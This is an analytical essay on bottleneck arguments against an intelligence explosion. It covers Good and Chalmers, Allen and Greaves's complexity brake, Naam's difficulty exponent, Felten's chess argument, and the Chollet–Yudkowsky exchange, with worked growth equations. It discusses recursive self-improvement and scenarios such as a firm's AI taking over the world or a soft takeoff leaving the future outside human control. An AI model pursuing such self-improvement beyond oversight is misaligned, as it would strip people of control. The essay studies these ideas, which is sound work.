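# Bottleneck arguments against an intelligence explosion: Paul Allen, Ramez Naam, François Chollet and their critics

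## The idea of an intelligence explosion and Paul Allen's complexity brake, 1965 to 2011

An intelligence explosion is a predicted runaway process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate and far surpasses human ability. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI system capable enough to help build a better one, which then helps build one better still, and so on. Some who take the idea seriously expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days, months or a few years. Others expect the process to be slow or to stall. The best-known skeptics include Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote on the subject with his colleague Mark Greaves in 2011; the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam; and the AI researcher François Chollet. All of them grant that machines might one day match people, but they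 doubt either that a runaway will follow or that it will come as soon as predicted.

### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the standard statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

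"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the conclusion needs a premise that Good left unstated, that each gain in intelligence leads to at least a proportional gain in the next generation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He gave the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gain instead stays at 10%, a machine a hundred times as capable as the starting point arrives in the 49th generation.

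Good made one guess about how hard it would be to go beyond human-level intelligence. He wrote that building a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but that if someone could do it, the machine could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He gave no calculation for this. Chalmers offered some support for proportionality, pointing out that the modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. This example is suggestive, but it compares two humans, and the premise has to hold for machines well past the human range. Chalmers ranked diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

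The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first based his case on speed, in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. He wrote that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems do that work and run on the faster chips that result, he argued, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later dropped this argument from hardware trends. He also added to Good's argument the idea of a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. A better tool ordinarily leaves the toolmaker's brain unchanged, but a seed AI improves the program that makes the improvements. It need not start at human level in everything, as long as it is good at rewriting its own code.

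The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve those same tools, repeatedly and in private, until it can more or less take over the world. He then asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

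The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a team to do that. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

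Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that what matters is how quickly a team's output increases its own capacity to produce, which he called recursivity, and he later titled a chapter "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". This seems right about Engelbart, since the mouse did not make anyone on the team more intelligent, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about where improvements come from. If progress takes thousands of small insights, a lone program rewriting itself has to come up with all of them. A developer that can run many AI researchers at once could divide that work among them. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff was already discussing a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a solitary seed AI than against an industry that uses AI to improve AI.

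### Three ways to doubt the loop

Skeptics have made three different kinds of claim, which people on both sides tend to run together.

One is diminishing returns, where each further gain in ability takes more research effort than the one before, as in Chalmers's shrinking percentages. Diminishing returns do not stop a loop on their own. The loop keeps its pace if each gain improves the researchers enough to make up for the extra effort the next one takes.

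A bottleneck is an input or step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the speed of the whole. The arithmetic is simple and a little surprising. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which 90 go on thinking and 10 on waiting for an experiment to finish. Speed up the thinking 1,000 times, and it takes 0.09 hours, or about five minutes. The experiment still takes 10 hours. The job now takes 10.09 hours in all, so it runs about 9.9 times faster, and no amount of further progress in thinking will ever push that figure past 10. In general, if a share $f$ of the work goes $s$ times faster, the whole goes

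$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law.

The result depends heavily on the size of the slow part. Shrinking it from 10% of the job to 1% raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. Even a tenfold speed-up hardly refutes an intelligence explosion, since it would fit a decade of progress into a year. Anyone who argues from a bottleneck needs to estimate its size and give some reason to think that faster researchers could not find a way around it.

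The remaining kind of claim is that the environment limits intelligence. On this view, a mind's ability depends on surroundings such as its teachers, its problems and the data it receives, so reworking the mind alone achieves little. Good's own machine would have learned from experience and from an instructor, much as a child does. If the skeptic is right about environments, that machine could rewrite its circuits overnight and would still need time to learn from its surroundings.

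### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

In October 2011 MIT Technology Review published the most widely discussed skeptical essay of the period, *The Singularity Isn't Near* by Allen and Greaves (2011). The essay criticized the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and its title reverses that of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. "Singularity" is the popular name for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds all human abilities. Kurzweil's followers expected it around 2045, a date based on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technologies improve exponentially. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted alongside the essay, Kurzweil expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate prevailing when he wrote.

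Allen and Greaves first objected that this extrapolation left out software. Computer hardware had improved on a fairly regular schedule, but they argued that running existing software faster would not produce a mind. The software would also have to become smarter, and there was no comparable schedule for that improvement.

Allen and Mark Greaves argued that smarter software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire. They considered ways around this requirement. AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects for AI, lists two of them in its outline of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*: duplicating a brain and building something equivalent from scratch. They thought duplication would fail because a scan shows a brain's parts but not how they behave. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*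 picked up, they compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight, which would take not only a complete diagram of its anatomy but also knowledge of how everything works together. They thought building from scratch was no more promising, because AI research was far from its goal and showed no sign of exponential improvement.

That leaves understanding the brain, and here Allen and Greaves introduced the idea their essay is remembered for. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they wrote, "we typically find that we require more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it, and theories grow more complicated. They called this the complexity brake. Their main example was neuroscience, where closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the work gets harder as knowledge accumulates. They added that scientific progress is irregular, because conceptual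 breakthroughs come unpredictably and occasionally one makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. They saw the same pattern in nuclear fusion and cancer research.

Allen and Greaves therefore concluded that neither the required understanding nor the singularity would arrive on Kurzweil's timetable. Their argument was about timing, since they supposed that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur" but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

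Allen and Greaves's argument also concerns progress towards human-level AI, and bears only indirectly on what happens afterwards. Good's loop starts once machines can design better machines, and Allen and Greaves doubted that people would build machines capable of this by 2045.

AI Impacts fairly complained that Allen's essay gives no rates of progress. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, the goal could be 20 years away or 200, and finding out would take comparable measures of past progress in neuroscience and AI. Research can also speed up while getting harder every year, if the effort put into it grows faster than the difficulty. Because the essay measures neither the difficulty nor the effort, it doesn't support a forecast for 2045 in either direction.

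### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, first complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book. Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and had not addressed the book's arguments. The reply makes two main points.

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design takes far less information to describe than its wiring. He had made the same case in *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001), where he estimated that describing the brain's connections alone would take a million times more information than the genome holds. The brain grows from the genome, so he reasoned that the genome cannot be a wiring diagram and must encode a much more compact process. That process repeatedly lays down similar structures, with a good deal of randomness, and leaves experience to organize the result. On this view, the number of connections is the wrong measure of the design's complexity.

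The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this line of thought in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010). Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays. But he argued that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake", that the brain won't work if all the neurons are identical, and that the genome does not contain the differences between them.

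Myers's objection is strong against anyone who hopes to reconstruct a working adult brain from its genome. It is weaker against the idea that a fairly simple starting design, plus a great deal of learning, can produce intelligence, because the learning then supplies the differences. Kurzweil's argument has another weakness, which Myers's point about snowflakes does not address. The argument shows at most that the initial design is short. A short design can still take decades to find, so its length does not support a prediction that it will be found by a particular date.

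Kurzweil also argued that one can model what a part of the brain does without copying every piece of it. He denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. In a passage that Hanson reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* (an "em" is a brain emulated in software), Kurzweil described a plan to learn how individual types of neuron work, then how functional modules connect, and to use the findings to guide AI. Hanson noticed that this put Kurzweil on Allen's side on whether one can copy a brain without understanding it. Both men looked to neuroscience for that understanding, but they disagreed about how much of it AI would need and how soon it would come.

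### Building without understanding

Other critics rejected the need for understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil all denied this, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. But emulation was not the only alternative. Chalmers had pointed out a year earlier that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or forethought. He had also listed machine learning among the possible routes to AI, in which people build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system then learns through exposure to the right environment.

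Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks. Their developers chose an architecture and a training procedure, supplied enormous amounts of text and other data, and let an algorithm adjust billions of connection strengths. None of them first worked out a theory of human cognition and then wrote it as software. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that the key variables are the size of the network and how long it trains, and that the brain's mysteriousness is poor evidence that human-level AI is far off. On this view, the bird analogy works against Allen and Greaves, because aircraft engineers did not need to simulate a bird.

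Good had partly anticipated this in 1965. He started from a premise close to Allen's, that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the brain or about thought. But he expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network that would learn the meanings of words through positive and negative reinforcement, so its builders might not need a detailed theory of meaning.

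The claim that building AI requires a science of cognition has therefore failed. Allen and Greaves also argued that the complexity brake slows AI research too, citing the brittleness of the programs of 2011. They said such programs could not infer, for example, that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. A commenter in the 2011 forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* replied that by the time AI could make inferences like that one, human-level AI would probably not be far away. Language models now make them routinely, so the commenter's view has held up better than the essay's.

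A broader claim survives, that each further step in research takes more resources than the last. There is good evidence for this in many fields, where keeping the rate of progress steady has taken more and more researchers. It may well be true of AI too. Developers got from the brittle programs of 2011 to today's systems by spending vastly more on computing power, data and staff, as one would expect if the brake were real and money had overcome it. Training large networks also largely replaced the work of understanding with a need for research compute, the computing power that developers use for experiments and training runs.

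Anyone who wants to explain the brain has to deal with all of its complexity, but engineers who only want a capable machine can drop an approach that has become too intricate and try a simpler one. The complexity brake therefore probably slows AI research less than it slows neuroscience, though how much less is an empirical question.

On this reading, the brake is a claim about diminishing returns, and it applies inside Good's loop as well as before it. But inside the loop, the amount of research effort also changes. Allen and Greaves were thinking of human scientists, whose numbers grow slowly and whose brains do not improve from one decade to the next. AI systems already do some of the research on their successors, and both their number and their ability can rise with each generation. Whether the loop then speeds up or fades depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the ability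 to overcome it, and Allen and Greaves did not estimate either.

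## Ramez Naam's argument that each smarter mind is harder to build, 2013 to 2014

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the dispute quantitatively, asking whether the gains from each round of recursive self-improvement are large enough to keep the process going. He called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

He used a number from nuclear physics to lay out the possible answers. In a reactor, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, $k$ reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same $k$, the reaction would have doubled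 every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on $k$.

For AI, a value below 1 would mean that self-improvement dies out. A value slightly above 1 would mean that AI gradually speeds up economic growth, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a value well above 1 and short cycles, and therefore a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, each step in the evolution of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) should have taken far longer than the last. But by his figures, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million years, less than the 3.2 million from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also pointed out that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of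 the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain design would have let the brain shrink and freed energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so he inferred that better designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

This is decent evidence against the idea that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve, but much weaker evidence against milder diminishing returns. Yudkowsky conceded that natural selection probably acted more strongly on brains as this period went on, so equal stretches of time may include increasing amounts of selection on brains. Evolution also selected minds for survival and reproduction, which are only a rough guide to how well a mind can do AI research.

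### Naam's square roots

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in two essays he wrote in 2014 for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he called a fast takeoff "almost certainly wrong" because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His example was chemistry, where simulating molecules was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is impractical for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest take time proportional to $N^2$ for a problem of size $N$, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

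Naam then supposed, "by analogy", that designing intelligence is an $N^2$ problem too. His second essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, supplied the definitions that make this precise. Intelligence means the ability to do AI research and development, and a human team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square, reaching level 2 takes 4 units of effort. The new AI is twice as able as the team, so it gets through 8 units in the same time. That is enough to reach level $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, which is 41% better than itself. The next AI manages an improvement of only 19%, and the one after that 9%. Each gain is the square root of the previous one, and together they multiply to

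$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \cdots = 2^{1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots} = 2.$$

The AI that the humans built therefore improves from level 2 to level 4 and then stops, because an AI at level 4 has 16 units of effort to spend, just enough to design another AI at level 4.

In his first version, Naam wrote that the AI could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself", as quoted by the essayist Gwern Branwen in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The 70% probably came from multiplying $\sqrt{2}$ by the human team's level of 1, which gives 1.41, or about 70% of the AI's level of 2. The correct number to multiply is 2, because the team's effort had already produced an AI at that level. Gwern objected that the original claim made no sense, since an AI could always "design" an equal by copying itself. Naam's updated text has the corrected sequence, with the first gain rounded to 40%.

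### What the ceiling depends on

Suppose more generally that reaching intelligence level $I$ takes total effort proportional to $I^p$, where $p$ is the difficulty exponent. Naam used $p = 2$ only as an example. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, charted several such assumptions, and Naam concluded from the chart that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it.

The ceiling in Naam's example follows from two unrealistic assumptions, that each AI gets only one design round of a fixed length and that it starts from nothing instead of building on the design it already has. An AI at level 4 that worked for two rounds would have 32 units of effort and could reach level 5.7, even starting from nothing.

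Now let the AI keep working and add to what earlier researchers have done. Total effort so far is $E = I^p$, in suitable units, and the AI adds to it at a rate equal to its own intelligence, so $dE/dt = I$. Differentiating $I^p$ gives $p\,I^{p-1}\,dI/dt = I$, and therefore

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I^{2-p}}{p}.$$

With $p = 2$ the right-hand side is a constant, so intelligence grows linearly with no ceiling. If the human team took four years to build the level 2 AI, that AI would reach level 4 after another four years and level 8 eight years after that. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so growth is far from a runaway. With $p = 1$ growth is exponential. The growth rate itself keeps rising only when $p$ is below 1.

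| Difficulty exponent $p$ | One round per AI, starting from nothing | Continuous work on the existing design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No ceiling, and ever larger percentage gains | Runaway |
| 1 | Doubles every round | Exponential |
| 1.1 | Ceiling at 2,048 times the human team | Eventually grows as $t^{10}$ |
| 1.5 | Ceiling at 8 times | Eventually grows as $t^2$ |
| 2 | Ceiling at 4 times | Linear |
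| 3 | Ceiling at 2.8 times | Eventually grows as $\sqrt{t}$ |

So Naam was wrong about the ceiling but right that there is no runaway when $p$ is above 1, as long as nothing else in the loop grows. Even under his own assumptions, "no takeoff" can be misleading, because at $p = 1.1$ the process converges only at about two thousand times the ability of the whole human team.

In the equation, a value of $p$ below 1 sends intelligence to infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this cannot happen if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, because only finitely many trips then fit before any given date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord's result matters little for whether AI leaves people behind, but it means the infinity is not a literal prediction.

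The hominid record looks less decisive in these terms. If intelligence rose linearly under steady selection pressure, then $p$ is about 1, which is on the boundary. Yudkowsky thought the record looked linear or somewhat better than linear, but he allowed that stronger selection could explain any faster-than-linear growth. Neither he nor Naam had a measurement of $p$ for AI research in 2014. Researchers attempted estimates only later, and Naam returned to the subject in 2026.

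### More copies and more computers

The equation so far describes a single AI on a fixed amount of hardware. Gwern thought that holding computation fixed was the glaring weakness in Naam's argument. One can describe diminishing returns as a shrinking gain from each unit of computation, which suggests a ceiling, or equally as a rising number of units needed for each doubling, in which case the AI needs more computers and there is no reason to expect a ceiling.

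How much this helps depends on where the computers come from. If there are $M$ copies of the AI and their work simply adds up, the growth rate is multiplied by $M$. A constant $M$ speeds up growth without changing the shape of the curve, so $p = 2$ still gives a straight line. If people keep building computers so that $M$ doubles every year, the case $p = 2$ settles into exponential growth, with intelligence also doubling every year. Naam noted that Baumbart's chart left out this kind of outside hardware improvement.

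The result changes more if the AI's own progress increases the number of copies, for example by making each one cheaper to run. When $M$ grows in proportion to $I$, the right-hand side of the equation becomes proportional to $I^{3-p}$. Naam's square law then gives exponential growth, and any $p$ below 2 gives runaway growth. This is the most damaging problem for his conclusion, because the same difficulty exponent that rules out an explosion for one AI can permit it for a growing population. This assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research. They would probably do less, since researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the threshold for runaway growth would then fall between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$.

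Copying also weakens another of Naam's points. He argued that the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for the tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people who built it and its hardware. That is plausible for a single AI, but a company that has one can run many copies, whereas training another human expert takes decades.

The science fiction writer William Hertling made this case in a friendly reply to Naam in February 2014. He agreed that a fast takeoff was unlikely and added his own reason, that testing takes time. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers and tries 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests, one round of improvement lasts 1.4 years. The AI could not test many ideas at once, because each test would need another 10,000 computers.

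Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. There could then be a civilization of such AIs, or individual ones running up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling called this a soft takeoff and thought it would put the future largely outside human control, with or without an intelligence explosion.

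Naam's testing example is a proper bottleneck argument, but a smarter AI could avoid part of the wait. It might choose better ideas and test 100 instead of 1,000, or try them first on small models. That would shorten the 1.4 years considerably but not eliminate the wait.

### Intel and the designers who stayed the same

Naam's second argument does not depend on any exponent. He pointed out that organizations with more than human intelligence already exist and work on improving themselves. His favorite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next ones. This loop had helped sustain Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Naam asked, in effect, why Intel had not seen a runaway if using your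 products to improve your products leads to one.

The main reason is that better chips gave Intel's engineers faster simulations and better design software but did not make the engineers think faster. Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction a year earlier, writing that the pace of Moore's Law "should be a function of the engineers". Intel's experience is good evidence about a feedback loop that improves only the tools, as with Engelbart's team, but weak evidence about one that improves the researchers.

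Intel provides some evidence of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky noted that the company had put exponentially more research hours and money into successive generations of chips, and Naam would expect a steady pace to take ever more effort. But computing power grew faster than the investment. By this measure, doubling performance took less than twice the effort, so the difficulty exponent for chips was below 1. This doesn't carry over directly to intelligence, because a chip that is twice as fast is not twice as good at designing chips. But it does show that rising effort alone doesn't mean a technology's exponent is above 1, as Naam's argument requires.

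### What happened to protein folding

Naam also listed protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids settles into its three-dimensional shape, among the problems that had stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. Gwern answers this example by pointing to AlphaFold 2, the neural network with which DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020. For many proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It learned from structures that experimenters had already worked out, without solving the Schrödinger equation or simulating the folding.

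AlphaFold did not make the exact calculation any easier, and much of the chemistry Naam mentioned, such as simulating how drugs behave in the body, is still difficult. But Naam's analogy used the difficulty of the exact calculation to judge how hard it would be to get a useful answer, and AlphaFold showed that this was a poor guide. AlphaFold also gives skeptics some support, because the known structures it learned from took decades of slow laboratory work, and a faster learning algorithm could not have replaced them.

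Gwern makes the same objection more generally. Results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly need good answers in ordinary cases. Naam himself used a standard example of an intractable problem, finding the shortest route through a large set of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

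Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating that implied it would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. So even if Naam were right that self-improvement stops at four times the ability of the original team, the resulting system could be very powerful. Good's prediction that machines would leave people far behind does not require unlimited growth.

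### Felten's logarithm

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten put forward a variant of Naam's argument, starting from computer chess, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% against them. Felten showed that the ratings of the best programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially.

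Felten then argued that if designing machines were like playing chess, the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so a machine would have to square its intelligence to double its rate of progress. Intelligence at time $T$ would then grow roughly as $T \log T$, which is barely faster than a straight line and very close to Naam's square law with continuous work. Felten found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" but admitted that nobody could know for sure. He put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued at greater length that the growth assumptions made by the hypothesis's defenders lack support.

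They do need to give an argument, but Felten's logarithm is also an assumption, and readers soon noticed that much of it comes from the choice of scale. Elo is itself logarithmic, so the same straight line becomes an exponential curve if one measures chess programs by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo is the natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

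A chess rating is a reasonable way to rank players, but it doesn't measure how much AI research a system gets done in a year, which is the relevant scale for recursive self-improvement. Ord also observes that progress in chess can be described equally well as linear or exponential, and that it is unclear which description is better.

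## François Chollet's essay and Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply, 2017

Allen, Naam and Felten treated intelligence as a quantity and asked how hard it is to increase. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, doubted that a mind has such a quantity on its own. He published his essay on November 27, 2017 as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". On his website, Chollet summarizes the essay as arguing that believers in an explosion misunderstand both the nature of intelligence and the behavior of systems that improve themselves.

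Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He judged only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, because he held that an invalid argument is a bad one even if its conclusion is true. He did not try to prove that an explosion will happen, so that question would remain open even if all his objections were correct.

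### No free lunch

Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. As he stated the theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

The theorem is true, and a small case shows why. There are 32 possible sequences of five coin flips. If all are equally likely, a forecaster who has seen four heads has learned nothing about the fifth flip, because only two sequences begin with four heads, and one ends in heads and the other in tails. The same holds for every other opening, so every method of forecasting the last flip is right half the time.

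Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world like that. If a real coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, it will probably land heads again. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that a coin has some fixed chance $\theta$ of landing heads and that, before any flips, every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

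$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{M+1}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{M}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta} = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about 2/3. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and it loses little accuracy if the coin turns out to be fair.

Prediction methods differ in how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one coin. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on all other coins. A person can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction is the most general of these methods. It is an ideal that can learn any pattern a short program could generate, but it is too demanding for any real computer.

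In his blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that using it to draw limits for AI was "not a promising sign". Chollet clearly lost this exchange. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in any useful sense, it would also show that people are no more general than octopuses, even though people have walked on the Moon. The theorem does imply that a learner needs some built-in assumptions and some experience. It doesn't determine how much experience, and Chollet argued next that a learner needs a great deal.

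### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He compared trying to raise intelligence by tuning the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

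Yudkowsky thought the feral children showed that a child's brain relies on culture, but not how much information culture supplies or whether an engineer could supply it some other way. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly without light, because our ancestors always had light and there was no selection for brains that could develop without it. They always had other people around them too. As for Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body, Yudkowsky expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they have learned to fly aircraft.

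Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable. In his post, Aaronson countered with the examples of von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives people influence, and mentioned the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis.

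Yudkowsky's better answer was that human brains hardly differ. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It also could not have contained much machinery that other brains lack, because complex abilities must be nearly universal in a species. Suppose an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favor the combination. So we can learn little about the limits of minds in general from the smartest human, just as we could have learned little from the smartest chimpanzee about whether anyone could build a rocket. This seems right to me, but it only removes a piece of evidence against very powerful minds.

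Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, the AI company DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as positive evidence. Human masters learn Go from teachers and records of many past games, and the original AlphaGo also started from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself, and within three days was far better than any human. If a program could surpass all human knowledge of Go that way, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why another could not surpass human understanding of how to reason or do science.

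Go is an unusually favorable case, though, because the program can produce all the experience it needs. It has the complete rules, it can play as fast as its computers allow, and every game ends with a clear winner. Mathematics comes close to this when software can check each proof, but most research does not. An AI researcher, for example, has to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method works. AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that a machine always needs human culture to surpass people, but it doesn't show how fast a machine could learn things that require slow experiments.

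Language models developed since then partly support Chollet's argument. They depend on human culture, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, but this dependence has not slowed AI progress much. A training run takes months, whereas a person's education takes decades, and developers can copy the finished model as often as they like.

### Civilization as the designer

Chollet's third argument was that civilization, rather than any single brain, designs AI, using its books, computers and accumulated science. He concluded that a superhuman AI could not build something greater than itself, just as no individual human can, and that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

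Yudkowsky called this a startling assertion. He imagined AI researchers running 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. They would have to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, so he guessed that progress might speed up 50 times instead of 1,000. He also guessed that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

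Neither number comes from a measurement, and by Amdahl's law the first amounts to assuming that only about 2% of the work can't be sped up. But Chollet's argument works only if the speed-up is close to zero, which is much harder to believe. Barak disagreed with him here too, arguing that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough.

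In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also argued that human brains combine badly. His example was a single chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. But the game is a poor model of research, because researchers can divide their work into separate problems in a way that players choosing a single chess move cannot.

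Like Hanson's objection, Chollet's point is weaker against a company that runs millions of AI researchers than against a lone machine, because such a company would have something like a civilization of its own. How closely it would resemble one is disputed. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author assume that the research effort of AI systems grows roughly in proportion to their computing power. A commenter on the paper's announcement objected that running two identical AI systems is not like hiring two researchers with different ideas and backgrounds. The co-author replied that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, and that in ordinary hiring each additional recruit tends to be less able than the last. The commenter answered that a large software firm staffed entirely by such copies would be "a literal groupthink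 factory". Both points are plausible. The dispute matters because a growing population of AIs can produce a runaway at a higher difficulty exponent if extra copies add nearly their full share of research effort.

### Linear science and exponential economies

In the last part of the essay, Chollet argued that self-improving systems are everywhere and none of them explodes. Better robots help make better robots, larger empires have larger armies to expand with, and richer investors have more money to invest. But in his view, sooner or later another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or opposing forces arise. He wrote that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off), and that no complex real-world system grows exponentially.

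Yudkowsky answered that world GDP refutes Chollet's bottleneck argument. The economy has grown exponentially, which means that every necessary input either kept up or was replaced. Chollet's example of investing doesn't support his argument either, since compound interest is the textbook case of exponential growth.

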